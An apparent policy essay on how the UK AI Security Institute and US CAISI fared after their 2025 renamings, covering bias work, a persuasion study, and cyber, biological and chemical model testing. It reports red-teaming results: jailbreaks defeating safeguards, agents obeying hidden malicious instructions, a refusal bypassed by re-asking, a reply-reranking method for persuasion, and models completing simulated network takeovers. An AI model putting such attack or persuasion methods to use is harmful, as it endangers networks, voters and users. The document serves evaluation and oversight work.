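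There is far better evidence that TRAINS survived than that it made a difference. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Developers often supplied versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many involved TRAINS, and its accounts do not attribute any report or benchmark to the taskforce. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is nuclear weapons.

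Its survival fits the pattern of the NSA's code work and American biodefence. TRAINS had some advantages over a programme on bias. "National Security" was in its name from the start, and its members already employed the experts, so keeping it going probably cost little.

The legal basis for TRAINS weakened in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. NIST had presented TRAINS as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the government dependent on single suppliers.

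The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and it does not mention CAISI or TRAINS. He gave the Defense Department (which his administration calls the Department of War), acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The NSA's AI Security Center was also to help form partnerships with willing companies, and these could include joint attempts to break the companies' models. The memorandum did not abolish TRAINS or cancel Lutnick's instruction that CAISI coordinate with security agencies, but it gave agencies with more money and access to secrets their own orders to do similar work.

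### Carson's and Carvão's readings

Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. In February 2025 he called the reported NIST cuts "a gift to China", but he was fairly pleased with the later renaming. MacKenzie quotes him in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as seeing a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson thought the focus on evaluating models and finding security flaws showed the administration understood that innovation and security go together. He still worried about whether CAISI would have enough resources and authority.

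Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former IBM executive, was less happy. The day after the announcement, he described a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory (Carvão, 2025). A month later, he and two Harvard students made a stronger case in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), arguing that the government was giving up long-term risk reduction and public accountability for speed and global competitiveness.

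Carvão and colleagues supported this with an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI strategy. Nearly 94 percent of responses from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of those from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer limits. However, people who write to the government about AI are not a cross-section of the public, and most of the large companies' submissions did not take the position that worried Carvão and colleagues.

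Carson's reading fits the testing record better. CAISI kept the same three main subjects, gained agreements with more companies and continued to chair TRAINS. It also did technical work with no obvious political purpose, such as the guidance NIST lists on the statistics of evaluating language models and an agreement to help with testing when the government buys AI. Outside organisations also remained involved, with NIST counting more than 290 in its AI consortium in March 2026.

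Carvão's reading fits the new duties better, especially the opposition to foreign regulation. It also fits how officials used CAISI's results. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, MeriTalk quoted Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful, calling the results preliminary and saying it was not endorsing any system.

Carvão draws too sharp a contrast on public accountability. Biden's memorandum had not required the old institute's long public reports on Claude and o1, and it was also full of concern about losing ground to competitors. Much of the disagreement is about what counted as the institute's "core mission". Carson was right that the mission continued if it was testing models for national security risks, but if it included civil rights and cooperation with other governments on shared rules, the June statement ended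 a good part of it, at least on paper.

Carson's worry about resources turned out to be reasonable, though funding began to shift toward CAISI. In budget slides from June 2026, NIST (2026) requested an extra $17 million for AI in fiscal 2027, partly to expand CAISI, while the budget request for its laboratory programmes fell from about $844 million to $729 million. The Action Plan gave CAISI no new authority, and it still needed developers' consent to test their models.

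## 2025: what happened to work on bias, misinformation and other societal harms

UK ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from AISI's agenda in February 2025, but the institute continued to study how chatbots persuade voters and how people come to rely on them emotionally. In the US, NIST removed fairness from its research agreements in March, three months before its AI institute received a security mandate. Neither government is known to have given another body comparable funding or model access to test frontier AI for bias.

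### What Britain ruled out

The UK government said that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek called this a significant departure from the 2023 remit, which had named both bias and misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that AISI would also stop focusing on disinformation. The official text doesn't mention disinformation, but the mistake is understandable because ministers didn't define "freedom of speech", which could refer to what chatbots refuse to discuss or to efforts against false claims online.

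Kyle repeated the exclusion in his letter to Chi Onwurah ten days later. He said his department was dealing with these subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme, and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that their AI systems are safe and fair.

### The persuasion study

AISI's best-known societal research was under way when the institute changed its name. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. Five of its ten authors worked at AISI. *Science* published the study in December 2025, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* presented it as the institute's own work with four universities.

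The researchers recruited more than 76,000 British adults online and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation.

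A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9). In the first experiment, talking to GPT-4o moved people 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers gave the models eight different sets of instructions. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, although much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns tailored messages.

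Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A group running a covert political campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot cheaply, without going through a company that might stop it.

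The table shows how the main changes affected persuasion and the share of the models' factual claims that were accurate, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, for open models with identical later training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version thought to be the same size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model choosing replies, for open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
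| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings mostly agreed with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift the views of people who initially disagreed by about 26 points, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a side effect of producing many claims quickly.

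These effects are large for a nine-minute conversation, but the participants were paid to take part in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute oversimplified one result by saying that persuasiveness rises with size for both open and commercial models. The underlying study found a clear trend for open models with identical later training, but no reliable one for commercial models, whose makers train them in different and undisclosed ways. A minister who read only the summary might worry too much about the next large model and too little about a small one trained to persuade.

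Hackenburg and colleagues also suggested that AI could become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) support this. The human persuaders included competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

### Voters and AI companions

AISI also kept working on misinformation, publishing "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?" seven months after the renaming. In the study's survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 percent of chatbot users had asked chatbots about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters. AISI also ran randomised trials, in which chatbots and ordinary internet searches increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount.

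That result is reassuring about using chatbots to find information, but it is much weaker evidence about chatbots instructed to change people's minds. AISI acknowledged that other studies had found more misinformation.

In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that 33 percent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Its researchers also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly rate, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The posts show that some people become very attached to these systems, but they don't show how common this is, because the most attached users are probably the most likely to post.

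The institute says it studies societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress", rather than more diffuse economic or environmental effects. This is a sensible criterion for a body that tests new models, and it allows the institute to study harms that have little to do with national security, such as emotional dependence. Of the societal harms in the 2023 plan, the *Trends Report* includes manipulation and psychological effects, but its chapter on societal impacts does not cover discrimination or privacy.

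Some of that work might not have happened even without Kyle's announcement. The two joint tests of 2024 had already left out bias, so the announcement may have stopped more planned work than work already under way.

### Who took over bias in Britain

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a weak substitute for AISI. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports funding of just over £465,000 for four projects, less than 1 percent of what AISI receives in a year. The challenge ended in March 2025, weeks after Kyle cited it to Parliament.

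The projects were useful, and all four teams found some bias. Coefficient Systems, a software company, had an AI model write near-identical CVs, gave them names associated with different ethnic groups and asked nine language models to rank them. One model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job. The other teams studied specialised systems used in hospitals, universities and finance. DSIT's account of the programme doesn't mention early access to frontier models or announce a successor.

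Two regulators that advised the teams have continued to work on AI: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Both have legal powers that AISI lacks, but they mostly deal with organisations that use AI, such as an employer sorting job applications. DSIT found that many commercial recruitment tools are "black boxes", which makes their decisions hard to challenge.

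University researchers can fill some of the gap. The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed the British public on using chatbots for emotional support and found that 67 percent of respondents trusted language models for health information. Researchers can run surveys like this without cooperation from AI companies, but can't use them to find out how an unreleased model will behave.

### The Alan Turing Institute

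The Alan Turing Institute ran one of the four fairness projects, testing a system that judges the tone of financial news. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute, telling it to concentrate on defence and national security. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he suggested changing its leadership and tied further government investment to the institute delivering his vision. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

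The institute agreed in August to step up its defence work. Staff had already alleged that Kyle was threatening to withdraw its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that the institute took 78 projects off its books. These were not necessarily all cancelled, as The Stack described the affected projects as closed, completed or spun out into other organisations. The total also doesn't show how many of the projects dealt with societal harms.

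An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) attributed the intervention to the institute's weak record, saying that researchers and former staff had criticised it for having little effect on British AI. The institute had also begun reorganising before Kyle's letter. Its poor performance doesn't explain why Kyle chose defence as the remedy, though it may well explain why he stepped in. On 30 October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would protect the institute's non-defence research. Baroness Lloyd's answer on 12 November confirmed that the reforms would shift the institute's focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

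### NIST's agreements and risk framework

In early March 2025 NIST sent a new research agreement to members of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with its AI institute. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a *Wired* report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, describes the changes. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped references to tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling material made by AI. According to B&T, the previous agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

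NIST took the terms off a list of skills, a milder step than the ban some reports suggested. B&T wrote that NIST had told scientists to avoid considering the three subjects, and Biometric Update said they had to remove all references to them from their objectives. A university could still study fairness with its own money, but members would have been right to conclude that NIST no longer wanted much of this work. In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

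In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In July 2026 the version on NIST's website still included guidance to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision on its website as "in progress".

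Even a full revision might remove less than critics fear. NIST's summary of the instruction doesn't mention fairness, and the framework separately lists fairness and the management of harmful bias among the qualities of trustworthy AI. The White House also allowed for some work on fake content when it asked NIST, in the Action Plan, to consider turning a programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into guidelines for courts.

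No federal agency is known to have taken over the testing of frontier models for discrimination. American discrimination law still applies to companies that use AI, but in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Much of the harm from a biased model would take that form. NIST put new money into other AI work. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026) describes a $20 million award, about twice what CAISI was due to receive for 2026, for two centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

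### Security or politics?

One explanation for the narrowing is that security work displaced all other work. Another is that the two governments disliked work on bias and misinformation for political reasons and used national security as a pretext for ending it.

In the United States, the order of events suggests that politics, more than the new focus on security, drove the move away from this work. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that AI should be free from "ideological bias", according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. NIST put the same phrase into its agreement the next month, but Lutnick didn't announce the security mandate until June. Security policy had also included such work before, since Biden's national security memorandum called for tests for discrimination.

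Conservative groups were pressing the institute at the same time. On 7 March 2025 the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, requested the institute's documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". This shows that the subject had become a political target, but not that the request influenced NIST.

American officials stated their objections openly, so the idea of a cover story fits the US case poorly. They also remained interested in some kinds of bias, such as Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

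British ministers showed no similar hostility, and were still funding research on AI discrimination when they removed the subject from AISI's remit. They may, however, have been considering how Washington would react. eWeek linked the renaming to a more business-friendly policy that was open to Silicon Valley investment. On the day Kyle spoke in Munich, Vance told the same conference that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing free speech. Freedom of speech had not been prominent in AISI's plans, so ruling it out is best explained as an attempt to reassure the Americans, but there is no direct evidence of this motive.

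The idea that security work crowded out other research fits the Turing Institute much better than AISI. Kyle asked the Turing to redirect its civilian research towards defence and made funding depend on the result. At AISI, research on persuasion was easy to justify as security work, but research on voters and AI companions also survived. The security framing seems to have narrowed AISI's societal research without ending it.

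### The case for a narrower institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has good reasons to leave bias to others. It has a little over 100 technical staff, and companies sometimes give testers only a short time with a new model, so testing for bias then would take time away from work on biological weapons. Bias testing can usually wait until after release. Coefficient's experiment needed little more than a set of CVs and access to the models, and a company can correct a biased model later, whereas nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen.

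This argument is convincing for tests before release but weaker for AISI's research as a whole. The persuasion study used publicly available models, so a similar study of bias would have competed with it for money and researchers, but not for early access. Few universities could afford an experiment with 76,000 participants. AISI could have tested models for bias after release and passed the results to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which can act on discrimination but has no comparable team for testing frontier models.

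## 2025 to 2026: the cyber, biological and chemical testing that continued

Both institutes kept testing AI models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities after "Safety" was removed from their names. AISI published detailed hacking results for named models and broader findings on biology and chemistry. CAISI's best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models. The tests probably led companies to fix some safeguards, but no company is known to have delayed a release because of a government test.

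### How a cyber range works

The hacking challenges in the 2024 joint tests were mostly separate puzzles. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, using what it learns on one machine to break into the next. For example, it might find a badly protected web server, discover a password in a file there, and use it to log in to a more important machine.

AISI has published the most about a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a small company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines spread over four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The designers planted the network's weaknesses. The model starts with access to the network, as if an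 earlier break-in had succeeded.

As in 2024, the model works by typing commands and reading the results. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. That many tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The testers usually repeat the exercise ten times, because a model that succeeds once may get stuck the next time.

They then count the complete takeovers and the average number of steps completed. The two scores can give different impressions, since a model that always stops at step 20 has a respectable average but never takes over the network. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten could still be useful to a criminal, who could try again or move on to another company. The failed attempts might set off alarms on a real network, but AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for being noticed.

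### AISI's hacking results

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 AI systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government promoted the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later they completed half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could do any expert-level task. Models still struggled with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks used to test hacking skills. In one range with nine hidden flags, models were getting better at finding the easiest of the first three flags but usually failed to find the other two.

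Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time.

AISI soon received a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version doubled the number of successful attempts on The Last Ones and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The table gives AISI's results on complete takeovers up to December 2026.

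| Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
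| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can handle. It works out how long a human expert would take on each of its separate hacking tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

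These estimates are rough because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the tests were too easy to measure the limit of its ability. The upward trend is much more certain than its rate. The pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any one model is left out, and results from METR, a nonprofit that does similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

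### Zero Energy

AISI's first cyber ranges had many vulnerabilities, so it spent five months building one that was properly defended. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers.

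*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range design set out in AISI's technical report. The simulated company manages its accounts and permissions through Active Directory, Microsoft's standard system for this, with separate installations for its corporate, management and research networks. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the machines. The model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. It had to gain control of the research network's Windows systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

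GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refers in its headline to the fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

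According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, where a model could make considerable progress by recognising familiar weaknesses.

The result has one serious flaw. A misconfigured router in the range let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had to defeat the defences on those services, which is impressive, but AISI would need to fix the router and rerun the test to know whether the models could break into the network it had meant to build.

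AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and there were no human defenders to respond to warnings from the security software. The network was small and used no cloud services, which AISI said was unusual for a modern organisation. Zero Energy could be easier to attack than a large company with a security team, but it also lacked the forgotten servers and careless employees that can make large companies vulnerable.

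Other evidence suggests that these models can also succeed outside simulations. Irregular, a private testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

Cyber testing in Britain continued and improved. AISI kept the mandate and staff for it, tested new models before release, and published its results even when its own mistakes made them less impressive. The security connection helped by letting the NCSC check whether Zero Energy's defences were realistic. But AISI had been tracking hacking ability since 2023, and it built harder ranges mainly because the models had beaten the old ones, a reason it would also have had as an AI Safety Institute.

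### The gap between open and closed models

Defenders need to know how soon criminals could download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. AISI estimated this delay by matching each leading open-weight model with an older closed model that scored about the same, then counting the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, on 70 separate hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

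The gap of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than the other model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was only five months behind on the separate tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best closed model at the time. So V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, and because a model might stall by losing track of a long plan even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

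Neither open model had caught up with Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has measured. If developers of open models can't repeat those jumps, the gap could widen again.

An older open model has some advantages for an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude Opus models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's account of real attacks in autumn 2026, in which criminals combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found that they were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, so the immediate danger for most organisations was faster attacks of an old kind.

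### Biology and chemistry

Testers can measure a model's knowledge of biology by asking it questions, which is cheap and quick to repeat for every new model. They can also put the same questions to scientists to learn whether the model knows more than people who work in the field. But to find out whether a beginner could put the model's answers to use, researchers have to run an uplift trial with beginners in a real laboratory. Such trials are slow and expensive, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results appear.

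AISI's *Trends Report* gives results from two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first passed the biology experts in early 2024. In 2025 they scored as much as 60 percent higher than the experts' 38 percent, which means the best model still got roughly four in ten of the biology questions wrong.

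AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI graders marked each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant it lacked something essential. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. On questions about why an experiment had failed, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts. By mid-2025 a model could also outperform experts when the question included a photograph, which matters because a beginner may not know how to describe what went wrong.

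In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology task, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An odds ratio makes the difference in success rates sound larger than it is. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with the model. That would still be a large benefit, but in writing protocols, not in carrying them out.

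The results in a real laboratory are much less clear. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with the internet alone. About 5.2 percent of the model group (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (roughly five). The difference was not statistically significant.

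The trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, because so few people in each group finished. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. The researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely.

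AISI mentions internal studies in which beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the people who used the model most may also have been the most determined. The most likely explanation for the different results is that models became very good at writing instructions before they became much help with the practical skills needed to follow them, such as keeping a sample uncontaminated.

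The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public evidence on models from mid-2025 but poor evidence on the models of December 2026. The first fully successful cyber range attack in AISI's testing came less than a year after that trial. Laboratory performance may improve more slowly because it depends on people's manual skill, but that is not enough reason to assume the trial's result still holds.

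Britain also continued biological and chemical testing and, unexpectedly, became more open about the results. In 2024, when AISI was still the Safety Institute, it withheld its biology results for both Claude and o1. Ten months after becoming the Security Institute, it published the *Trends Report*, which contained more about biology than AISI's earlier report on either model. The *Trends Report* is meant to describe general progress, though, and AISI warns against using it to compare particular models. AISI also keeps the riskiest test questions secret.

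### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese AI in September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked on. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

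The large gap in safeguards was useful to know for anyone thinking of building a product on DeepSeek, but it didn't show that the American models were secure. AISI's jailbreak had defeated Claude's safeguards in 2024, and by the end of 2025 AISI had found a jailbreak for each system it had tested, each of which worked across many kinds of harmful request. A test with a common jailbreak measures protection against casual misuse, and a skilled attacker would probably have got past the American safeguards as well.

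CAISI's claim about cost depended heavily on what it compared. It found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. AISI later compared different models and found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both always solved. Both results can be right, since American companies sell both cheap and expensive models, but neither shows which country's AI is cheaper in general.

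Rankings of AI models' hacking ability can depend on how the models are tested. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models without the supporting software that usually helps a model plan and use tools. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the simulated break-in. As the title indicates, adding an inexpensive piece of software undid the ranking. A government that wants to know what an adversary's hackers can do should test models with such software, because the hackers will use it.

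The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known software flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. According to The Decoder, the test covers 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scores how far a model gets with each. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 scored far lower but beat GLM-5.2, making it the strongest open-weight model on the test. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

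Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's weights at the end of July. The institutes described the model's abilities a few days before anyone could download it, which gave governments and companies an unusually timely warning.

These evaluations show that American cyber testing continued, but they are not a representative sample of it. CAISI had completed many more evaluations than it had published in detail. Evaluations of foreign models are unlikely to offend the American companies whose cooperation CAISI needs, and they fit the duties Lutnick added in 2025. So the public could read about weaknesses in Chinese models more easily than about CAISI's findings on American ones.

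### DualChem

The best public evidence of American chemical testing is DualChem, released on 28 October 2026 by Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. Scale had agreed to work with the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in February 2025, and the partnership continued through the institute's two later name changes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale executive says the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

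Experts wrote or selected the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry test, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Most earlier chemistry tests used obviously harmful requests, but DualChem's questions could come from either a student or someone planning an attack, which makes them more realistic and much harder for a model to judge. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly.

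The models were worse at judging and responding to risk than at chemistry. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Answering most ambiguous questions is not necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask them are harmless. It is more worrying that the risk seemed to have little effect on whether the models answered. Researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

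Scale described DualChem as a way to study how much a model could help a beginner. It may give some indication, but it is a question-and-answer test that involves no beginners or laboratory work. Scale also has commercial interests in the subject. It hopes the government will order similar tests in other fields, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought almost half of Scale in 2025. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training their models on them, but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

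Biology is the hardest part of the American record to assess. Biological risk stayed in the institute's mandate, and US AISI had published results on laboratory questions in 2024. But the DeepSeek evaluation was not mainly about biological risk, and the Kimi K3 assessment dealt only with hacking. CAISI may well have tested American models for biological risks without publishing the results.

### Repairs and release decisions

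AISI's clearest effect has been on safeguards, because companies can repair the weaknesses it reports. The *Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got the first to answer dangerous biology questions. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Companies were also developing better monitoring and training themselves, but repeated attacks by skilled outsiders very likely contributed to the improvement.

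Protections against biological misuse improved much more than those in other areas, and AISI found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Companies seem to have improved the safeguards they worked on hardest. This suggests that testing can direct a company's attention to a problem, and that problems nobody tests for may get less of it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found and fixed several real problems in its own research platform when it trialled frontier models on it. AISI passes its results to the NCSC, which turned the Zero Energy findings into advice. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh told organisations that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. It is too early to know how many will act on this.

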